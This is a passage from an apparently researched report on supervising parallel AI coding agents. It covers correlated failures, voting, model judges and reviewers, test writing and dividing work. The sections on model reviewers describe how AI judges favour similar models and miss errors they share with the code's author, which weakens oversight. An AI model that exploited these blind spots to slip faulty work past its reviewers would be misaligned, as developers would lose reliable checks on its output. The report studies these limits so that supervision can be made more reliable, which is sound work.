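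On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. That ratio of 3.7 understates how closely the failures matched, because about 85 of the expected 115 come from a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs and would often have overlapped with others by chance. In each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

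Most of the overlap came from a mistake about circles. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0), but the circle passing through them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

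Changing the agent or language did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) and 81 of 146 pairs in different languages (55%).

Ron and colleagues traced many of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. They found that it was ambiguous about how to compare angles, which affected programs by one Gemini model. The circle mistake looks more like the students' mistakes, because the question of whether points fit inside a circle was clear but the geometric method used to answer it was wrong.

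### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

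The paper presents the lower mean as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. But the worst program's 10,469 failures, averaged over all 48 programs, account for about 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program mean. The other 47 programs average 173 failures, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. A developer could have achieved much of this improvement by testing the programs more thoroughly and discarding that one.

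Voting could not remove the circle mistake when at least two of the three programs in a group made it. The published totals match what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. At least two of those programs would then appear in 5,406 (31%) of the possible groups of three, and the failures of these groups would account for almost all of the mean of 131 failures per group that remained after voting. If failures had been independent, the mean would have been about 0.3.

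Increasing the group size would reduce errors only slowly. If 18 of 48 programs share a fault, the faulty programs form a majority in 31% of groups of three and 27% of groups of five. If more than half shared it, voting would increase errors, because the faulty programs would usually outvote the correct ones.

Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs in 1986, compared with 3 for the agents' programs. The students' shared faults were more varied and often made programs fail together on only some inputs. For example, four students wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs.

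None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any of the million inputs, so any one of them would have done at least as well as any vote. Adding two programs with the circle mistake would have spoiled its results on 419 inputs. But before the full test, a developer would have had trouble telling the correct programs from the faulty ones, because a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests. The experiment used only one specification and one attempt per combination of harness, model and language, so it doesn't show that Codex would do best on other problems.

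### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Nogueira and colleagues also measured voting across all 224 of their problems, which came from programming contests. The models wrote short programs in five languages in response to three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each group of remaining programs, they took a majority vote on every test and counted the group as correct only if the vote passed all of them.

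Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To separate the effect of correlated failures from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated

share of possible gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

Groups of three achieved 43% of the possible gain and groups of five achieved 44%. The table compares groups whose members had the same model, language or prompt with groups that mixed them.

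| What the group shared or mixed | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and all 12 models gained more from being combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, so rewording a task for six copies of one agent is unlikely to make their failures much more independent.

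Same-model groups were nevertheless more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.92 with three programs and 0.94 with five, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for mixed groups. This is because programs that failed basic tests were discarded, so strong models kept more programs and formed many more of the same-model groups. If a strong model has ten programs left and a weak one has four, the strong model can form 120 groups of three by itself, while the weak model can form only 4. The strong model then supplies 71% of the programs and 97% of the same-model groups, but only 58% of the members of mixed groups.

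The difference in reliability therefore doesn't show that copying a model makes voting more effective. But absolute reliability matters to a developer choosing which agent to use. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The pairing with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five, but it was also less reliable than GPT-OSS alone.

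Nogueira and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, and contest problems are much shorter and better specified than most repository work. Agents would have more chances to make the same wrong assumption when requirements are ambiguous, so the gain from voting could be smaller in ordinary projects.

### Tasks that every model fails

A developer can also use several agents on one task by choosing the best result instead of taking a vote. Success then requires only one good result and some way of recognizing it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the all-fail rate limits every such method, including voting, as long as it returns one of the models' own answers:

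largest possible gain = failure rate of the best model − all-fail rate

Chen measured both rates for current models. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 questions (5.2%) from a mathematics benchmark. In a smaller set of 18 models, all failed the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%). The best single model solved 52 of the programming problems, and at least one model solved 58. Choosing perfectly among the 18 models' answers would therefore have solved only six more problems than the best model.

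Chen compared these all-fail rates with predictions based on how often pairs of models failed together. The simplest version assumes that each question's difficulty affects every model and that each model's results also vary randomly and independently. A more detailed version uses a separate correlation for every pair. The simplest version predicted that all 67 models would fail 2.1% of the mathematics questions, and the detailed version predicted 2.3%, both less than half the observed rate. For programming, the predictions were roughly 2.6% and 4.7%, respectively.

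The prediction depends heavily on which correlation is used. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results, but the simple model requires the correlation between their underlying tendencies to fail. The mistake made the observed all-fail rate on the mathematics questions look 32 times higher than predicted, instead of about 2.5 times. The corrected gap shrinks for smaller groups and disappears for two models, so a developer combining three agents should expect a smaller error than Chen found with 67.

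Both counts are small. Exact 95% confidence intervals run from 3.0% to 8.1% for mathematics and from 2.6% to 17.6% for programming. The difference between predicted and observed all-fail rates in programming is only two or three problems. A few faulty questions could also affect the results, as they did in Bradley's study. The results therefore don't provide a precise rate for other work.

### When a vote does worse than its best member

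Selecting the right answer can be much harder than producing it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which often made that option the most popular answer.

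When models differ in ability, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone, because two weaker models can agree with each other and outvote it. Chen tested every possible group of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard set of questions and 2 points on an easier set.

When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, mixing them had a small benefit. On one set of questions, a group of three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best model. On the mathematics benchmark, the difference was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Repeating the best model is a useful comparison because it takes as many runs as mixing. Without it, a developer could attribute a gain to mixing when another run of the same model would also have produced it.

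A weak model can still contribute useful votes. In *BioEVAL* (2026), the best group of five models for bioengineering questions included the very small Qwen-3.5-0.8B. The group reached 92.5% accuracy, against 90.0% for the best single model, or about nine more correct answers out of 359. But the group was selected and scored on the same questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

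These studies mostly used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to how often all coding agents fail the same task. With only four options, at least one of many models may guess correctly. Chen tested this by asking 79 science questions with and without the options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all the models failed the same 10 questions (12.7%). A panel of five language models graded the open answers, so some of those 10 may be grading errors, though the graders usually agreed.

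### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues report that stronger models' failures are more distinct. The two groups measured shared errors differently. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira and colleagues scored pairs of faulty programs by how far their shared test failures exceeded chance. Two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and a misconception shared by two models does not always make them fail the same tests.

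For two programs run on the same *T* tests, Nogueira and colleagues' score is the correlation ρ between the programs' failures across those tests, multiplied by √(*T* − 1). Like ρ, the score has a lower maximum when one program fails many more tests than the other. With ten tests, the score is 3 if both programs fail only the same one. If one program fails a single test and the other fails that test and four more, the score is only 1, even though the failures overlap as much as they can.

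Strong models paired with weaker ones would thus tend to get low scores even if the weaker models failed everywhere the strong ones did. This could explain part of the finding, but another part appears to be real, because the strongest models avoided some simple mistakes that several weaker ones made. On one problem, for example, 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly came from four models, and none came from the strongest models.

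The results are compatible because a stronger model can make fewer of the mistakes common among weak models and still share its remaining mistakes with other strong models. Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs generated repeatedly by one strong model still failed alike. Neither result shows how often two leading coding agents will both fail a developer's next task.

### Giving different models different tasks

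When each agent has its own task, the others can't outvote it, but mixing models can still limit how many agents stop at once. In the earlier example, a shared fault stops all six agents 5% of the time. Suppose the fault is an outage at the provider, and the developer moves three agents to a second provider with equally frequent but unrelated outages. All six agents are then stopped together only 0.25% of the time, but exactly three are stopped 9.5% of the time. Each agent still loses 5% of its time, so the average loss does not change.

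The effect on the supervisor depends on whether agents need separate repairs or share one. If each agent needs its own 10-minute repair and one fault stops all six, the agents lose 210 minutes in total. If two faults each stop three agents, they lose 120 minutes in total, because the queues are shorter. But if one repair restarts every agent that uses a provider, the supervisor has two sets of shared repairs to make. In the earlier calculation with conflicts, this raises the load for five agents from 58 to 61 minutes per hour, so one person can supervise four agents instead of five.

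Mixing could also improve results if the developer knew which model was best at which kind of task. Chen tested something similar with routers, programs that read a question and choose a model to answer it. On a set of mostly easy questions, choosing perfectly among 15 models for each question would have raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over always using the best overall model. The most successful router achieved 9% of that gain, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best overall model. A fourth, which gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best overall model.

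This is indirect evidence for software development, where tasks are longer and a developer may know from experience that one agent handles, say, database changes badly. But it suggests that general descriptions of models' strengths are a poor guide for dividing work. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which tested models on writing tests for existing repositories, found that three leading models solved many of the same problems but also some different ones. Such differences are useful only if the developer can predict them or recognize a failure and try another model.

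Nobody appears to have measured whether spreading separate coding tasks across models reduces the number of agents that need help at once. If outages are the main concern, a developer can set up a second provider and use it only when the first is unavailable, which avoids giving routine work to a weaker model. This would not protect against an unnoticed defect, because nothing would prompt the developer to switch.

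### Choosing a mix

Models from different companies can still fail in the same ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by compressing their responses to unrelated prompts, since texts with similar structure compress better together. Under majority vote, the groups of five models rated most diverse by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. The method doesn't require graded tasks, but the benefit was modest and the study did not test coding agents.

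Selecting models by directly measuring their shared failures also produces small gains. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose groups of three from 11 small open models. Choosing models that were accurate and made different errors gave an average accuracy of 75.52%, compared with 74.72% when choosing by accuracy alone. On four of the seven benchmarks, both methods chose the same three models. The strongest models were often the most similar, so the best partner was sometimes a slightly weaker model.

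A developer can apply the same idea to finished tasks from their own repository by running each candidate from the original code and checking the results with tests that the agents cannot see. Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, each attempt 50 tasks:

| Agents | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 15 |
| Both A and B | 9 |
| Both A and C | 5 |

The best partner for A depends on how the developer will use it. If the two agents will take separate tasks in equal numbers, B is better, because the pair would fail an average of 11 tasks in 50, compared with 12.5 for A and C. If the second agent will retry the tasks that A fails, C is better despite being the weakest agent, because it would leave 5 tasks unsolved instead of 9. A second run of A could also be a better retry than B, since it would need to solve only two of A's ten failures.

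Fifty tasks are enough to show that one candidate is much worse than the others, but not to separate candidates that are close. Five joint failures in 50 are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 22%. Teng and colleagues found that a few hundred questions were enough to choose a group reliably, but most developers couldn't create that many realistic coding tasks. A developer who compares many combinations should also set aside some tasks for a final test, since the best combination's score will be partly due to luck.

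The gain from mixing must outweigh the added work of supervision. Each tool has its own settings, instruction format and typical behavior, so a developer who switches between them may take longer to understand what an agent is doing. If this adds 2 minutes to each 10-minute interaction in the baseline example, fan-out falls from six to 50/12 + 1 = 5.2, which in practice means five agents. A weaker agent may also need help more often. Merge conflicts could increase too, although the earlier comparison of pull requests was inconclusive.

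## Having one model review another's work

A supervisor can save time by having a model review each agent's change and reading only the changes the model rejects. In the earlier example, 15 minutes of review per change cut the number of agents one person can supervise from six to three. But a reviewer can't catch mistakes it shares with the author. If both models misread a requirement in the same way, the reviewer will approve the faulty change.

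Suppose agents write 100 patches, 20 of which are faulty. A reviewer that misses 30% of the faulty patches lets 6 through. One that misses 60%, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the author, lets 12 through. The table also assumes that either reviewer rejects 10% of the 80 correct patches.

| | Reviewer that misses 30% | Reviewer that misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches accepted | 6 | 12 |
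| Faulty patches rejected | 14 | 8 |
| Correct patches rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Patches the developer has to read | 22 | 16 |
| Share of accepted patches that are faulty | 7.7% | 14.3% |

The amount of reading a reviewer saves is a poor measure of its quality, because the worse reviewer seems to save more time by rejecting fewer patches. If the developer spends 15 minutes on each rejected patch, review takes an average of 2.4 minutes per patch with the worse reviewer and 3.3 with the better one. Adding this time to each 10-minute interaction gives a fan-out of 5.0 with the worse reviewer and 4.8 with the better one, or five whole agents against four.

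When an AI product reviews an agent's pull request on GitHub, it is usually the same product that wrote the pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8%). The product that wrote the pull request reviewed 208,145, a different product reviewed 45,269, and some pull requests had both kinds of review. Different products can run the same base model, so these figures don't show how often the reviewing model differed from the one that wrote the code.

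### How much model judges have in common

Models tend to judge similar models more leniently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were right, without showing them the correct answers. They measured similarity separately, by how much more two models' multiple-choice answers agreed than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

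Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and neither shows what causes the similarity.

Adding judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes. Guneet Kohli asked the models whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, the panel's majority matched the majority of 100 people 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right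 only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the supposed errors are debatable. But differences in difficulty explained little of the shortfall. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

### Accuracy and model family

One way to try to reduce shared errors is to choose a reviewer from a different company or model family. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps. They gave fixed claims from five datasets to 15 open-weight models from five families, and measured how often each pair of models accepted the same false claim. They read the models' verdicts with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. They used two kinds of probe, which separate true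 claims from false ones in different ways.

| Probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean | False claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Correlation between errors | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False claims that both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but had little effect on how many false claims both models accepted. The joint-failure formula explains this result, since two models that are often wrong will accept many of the same false claims even if their errors are independent. This overlap expected by chance accounted for about half of the shared errors. The following table applies the formula to an author model that accepts 20% of false claims, paired with each of four possible reviewers.

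| Reviewer | False claims it accepts | Correlation with author | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

In this example, halving the reviewer's error rate helps about twice as much as switching to a reviewer from a different model family. Switching can even make the results worse if the new reviewer is less accurate.

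The measured result is partly due to which models were available. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these two models were less accurate than average. They could only appear in mixed pairs, which made mixing look worse. Without them, mixing families lowered the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one probe and left them at 8.4% with the other. Shared errors in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models come from different families does little to predict how many errors they share.

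Gorbett and colleagues found more evidence that accuracy matters when they compared the mass-mean probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers, so the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy.

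On average, the less accurate probe in a pair disagreed with only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors. At least for factual claims, a reviewer could therefore plausibly miss 60% of the author's mistakes, as in the example of 100 patches.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both have accepted the same false claim.

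This check misses consistent errors. If "smaller" is true and "larger" is false, a model that rejects "smaller" and accepts "larger" is wrong both times but hasn't contradicted itself. In the paper's example, two models each judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check finds 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, which look the same as correct answers.

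The check therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors. No analysis of the verdicts can raise that minimum without the correct answers or further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict unchanged. For the models' own answers, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes, it found 5% to 77%.

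A developer could apply the same idea by asking a reviewer in separate sessions whether a patch accepts expired coupons and whether it rejects them. The two questions must be exact opposites, unlike "always clears the cache" and "never clears the cache", which can both be false. If the reviewer contradicts itself, it hasn't understood the patch, but it may give consistent but wrong answers if it has misread the requirement.

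### Model reviewers tested on code

Results on factual claims only partly carry over to code. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed claims, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work. But a code reviewer can often run the program, which might reveal a mistake that both models would make if they only read the code. Several experiments in 2026 tested code review directly.

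In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, so it could repair a faulty draft or break a correct one.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
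|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts, so a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33, but it was also the stronger programmer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it did better because it was a different model or a more capable one. Having GPT-5.5 review Claude's drafts did more harm than good. Claude working alone solved two more problems than GPT-5.5 did with Claude reviewing its drafts, at about half the cost, so a developer with access to both would have done better to have Claude write the code.

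Song (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song's procedure planted 150 errors in them. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. If the two models had found errors independently, together they would have found 64%. A weaker reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work, and on the code alone Claude scored highest. These results are tentative because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the errors and nobody checked its matches by hand.

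Both experiments used short, self-contained pieces of work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, instead used 90 agent-written patches for Django that had all passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later recheck showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models of different sizes reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, and they could run code. Depending on the model and effort, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. (Two of the three researchers work for a company whose agent harness uses this kind of review.)

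At its default effort, the largest model, Opus, accepted 47% of the faulty patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. At these rates, it would accept about 9 of the 20 faulty patches in the example of 100 patches and reject about 5 of the 80 correct ones.

The reviewers may have been better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that checked the requirements judged that the original request didn't call for the behavior that the stricter test checked. The request clearly called for it in only six cases, and Opus accepted one of those six patches at its default effort. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments, where a developer who reads only the verdict would miss it.

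A second reviewer from the same family added little. Opus at default effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches, and the small model Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of Haiku's were patches Opus had also rejected. Rejecting every patch that either model rejected would still have let 21 wrong patches through, compared with about 13 if the two had missed patches independently.

Model reviewers can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements. At the 59% rate, a developer would have to look at 47 of the 80 correct patches in the example.

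The difference in missed faults probably depends a lot on which faults the reviewers saw. Shen and colleagues used only patches that had already passed a set of tests, so the obvious mistakes were gone. If a developer runs tests before the model review, the reviewer will probably miss a larger share of the remaining faults than it would in untested code.

### Checks that do not rely on a model's judgment

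A type checker examines code without running it and reports values of the wrong kind and function calls that don't match the function's definition. If the code contains enough type information, it would catch many conflicts like those Xia and colleagues constructed by renaming a function or adding a required argument. It wouldn't catch a wrong price, because the value would still be a number.

A test can catch a wrong price only if it expects the right one. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied what happens when a model writes tests after the code. The researchers collected faulty programs that still passed at least half of a benchmark's tests, and asked five models to write new tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The new tests detected about 14% of the faults when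 the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's earlier answer, and 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new session.

Giving the model both the description and the faulty code worked barely better than giving it the code alone, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the difference. The likely reason is that the tests expected the wrong results. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes how a model that sees faulty code assumes the code's behavior is intended and writes a test that requires it.

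Writing the tests first avoids this influence, but three-quarters of the faults still went undetected. A model that misreads a description when writing the code may also misread it when writing the tests, whichever comes first. So someone who knows what the program should do has to write or check the expected results. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) likewise concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person.

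A reference implementation, a trusted program that does the same job, gives the expected result for any input. Knight and Leveson could count failures on a million inputs because they had one. New features rarely come with a reference, but when an agent speeds up, reorganizes or translates existing code, the developer can compare the new version's output with the old version's. The old version may be wrong, and tests based on one solution can demand irrelevant details. Shen and colleagues reclassified seven patches as correct because the tests had required details of the official solution that the request never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function.

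The table shows how these checks, applied to the merged code, would handle two faults from earlier examples: a call to a function that another agent has renamed, and a wrong rounding rule in the instructions all the agents share.

| Check | Call to a renamed function | Wrong rounding rule in shared instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Finds it if the code has enough type information | Misses it |
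| Tests by an agent with the same instructions | Find it if they run the call | Miss it, because they expect the same wrong result |
| Tests by a person who knows the rule | Find it if they run the call | Find it if they include a price that the two rules round differently |
| Comparison with the old version | Finds it if an input reaches the call | Finds it if the old version rounds correctly |
| Review by a model | May find it | Likely misses it unless the model also sees the correct rule |

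A developer can measure a model reviewer's accuracy by giving it a mix of correct patches and patches with known faults, all of which have passed the project's usual checks. Twenty faulty patches are too few for a precise result, because a reviewer that misses 6 of them could have a true miss rate from 12% to 54%. Giving two reviewers the same patches makes their comparison more precise and also shows which faults both miss.

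## Separating workspaces and dividing the work

Tests and reviews find a collision only after the agents have done the work. A supervisor can prevent many collisions by deciding which tasks run at the same time, which files each agent edits, where each agent works and how finished changes reach the main branch. These decisions don't make the agents' mistakes less alike, because the agents still share a base model and instructions.

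### Splitting tasks by dependency

Some tasks have to wait for others. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which a manager agent draws up a dependency graph, which links each piece of work to the pieces it relies on, before assigning anything. The manager assigns a piece only after other agents have finished and merged everything it relies on, and gives files that depend heavily on each other to a single agent.

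This order prevents semantic conflicts between dependent tasks. If agent A renames a function and agent B starts from the merged result, B sees the new name. But B has to wait, which limits how many agents are useful. Suppose six tasks take an hour each, and three of them need a function that a fourth will add. In the first hour, one agent can add the function while two others do the unrelated tasks. In the second hour, the same three agents can do the remaining tasks. Six agents would also take two hours.

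If dependent tasks must run at the same time, the developer can at least settle the interface between them first by specifying the function's name, arguments and the kind of result it returns. Li and colleagues describe a run in which nobody did this. One subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". This and other mismatches made nine tests fail.

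A plan can also leave out something essential. In another of Li and colleagues' runs, a main agent split the work of rebuilding a library among five subagents but assigned the core module to none of them, and the result passed none of the tests. Geng and Neubig compared two runs on the same library. The run in which the manager assigned a file that much of the library relied on passed 34.3% of the tests, and the run in which it left that file unassigned passed 8.7%. A single agent passed 17.4%.

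Splitting one large task among several agents often isn't worthwhile. Li and colleagues ran three products on 354 tasks with and without subagents. With subagents, the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), and all three took longer on average. In the 366 cases where a product solved the same task both ways, it finished sooner with subagents in only 102. On the four benchmarks of long tasks, the average change in the share of tests passed with subagents ranged from a drop of 8.3 percentage points, on the benchmark with the smallest programs, to a rise of 4.3 points, on the one with the largest.

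*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* found that subagents improved results by about 1 to 5 points on randomly chosen tasks, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. For the same cost, one agent did at least as well. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent passed 47% of the tests and a group passed 77%. Adding one sentence that told the single agent to explore the original program before writing code raised its result to 75%. With a newer model, the single agent passed 88% without that sentence, and subagents added only 2 points. In both studies an agent decided how to divide the task, and a developer who knows the code might divide it better.

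### Assigning files and modules

Tasks that can run at the same time still need boundaries. Of the 14 people whom Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 divided code or tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. Two kept each agent in a separate project, and another let agents overlap and resolved the conflicts afterward.

If all the agents start from the same commit and no two edit the same file, Git will find no overlapping edits. Semantic conflicts can still occur, because code in one file relies on code in others. The main difficulty with this division is that many tasks need to change the same files, such as the list of pages in a web application. Geng and Neubig told their agents not to commit changes to certain shared files, so somebody has to make those changes before or after the parallel work.

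Agents that share one folder may not stay apart just because someone tells them to. Geng and Neubig compared three arrangements using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Arrangement | Score on writing Python libraries | Score on reproducing research papers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Several agents in one folder, told to keep to their own files | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| Several agents, each with a worktree | 59.1% | 63.3% |

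Instructions helped with the libraries, where the existing files and tests show the boundaries. For the papers, the manager had to infer a structure from the text, and agents sharing one folder did slightly worse than a single agent. Worktrees had only a three-point advantage on the libraries, so the papers are the stronger evidence for using worktrees.

On the libraries, the group with worktrees cost more than four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long. Four agents did better than two, but eight did worse than four. Geng and Neubig attribute the decline to dividing the work too finely, which left more to integrate and more conflicts to resolve.

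### Planning compared with warnings

A developer could assign files to agents in advance, or let the agents start freely and warn them when their edits begin to overlap. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compares the two approaches using NP-Bench, a benchmark that tests a planner Muku also built. For each task, the planner needs a list of the files the task will change and the interfaces it relies on. The planner lets tasks run together only if their files don't overlap, and it merges a change to an interface before the code that uses it. Subramanian and colleagues mention Cassandra, a tool from before coding agents that schedules tasks to reduce expected conflicts.

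The main comparison used nine scripted scenarios, in which simple programs made prepared edits and Git merged them:

| | No coordination | Warnings | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that merged cleanly and passed a final check | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Merge conflicts | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Lines that needed rework | 54 | 49 | 0 |

The one success without coordination was a scenario with unrelated tasks, where there was nothing to coordinate.

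Warnings come too late when agents edit at the same time, because the warning system can react only to a change that already exists. Suppose agents A and B both start rewriting a function at 9:00 and save at 9:04. The system detects A's edit and warns B at 9:05, after B has written the conflicting code. If B had started at 9:30, the warning would have arrived in time. In Muku's scenarios, warnings worked as well as the planner when one task followed another, but no better than having no warnings when the tasks ran at once. In a further test, up to 32 scripted agents rewrote the same file, and warnings prevented none of the conflicts.

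The agents were scripted to make the safe edit whenever the planner had told them to or a warning had arrived in time, and to make the conflicting edit otherwise. Muku also wrote each task's list of files by hand. With accurate lists and agents that always followed instructions, the planner could hardly fail. The nine successes therefore confirm that it works as designed, but they don't show that live agents keep to their assignments or that a developer can predict which files a task will need.

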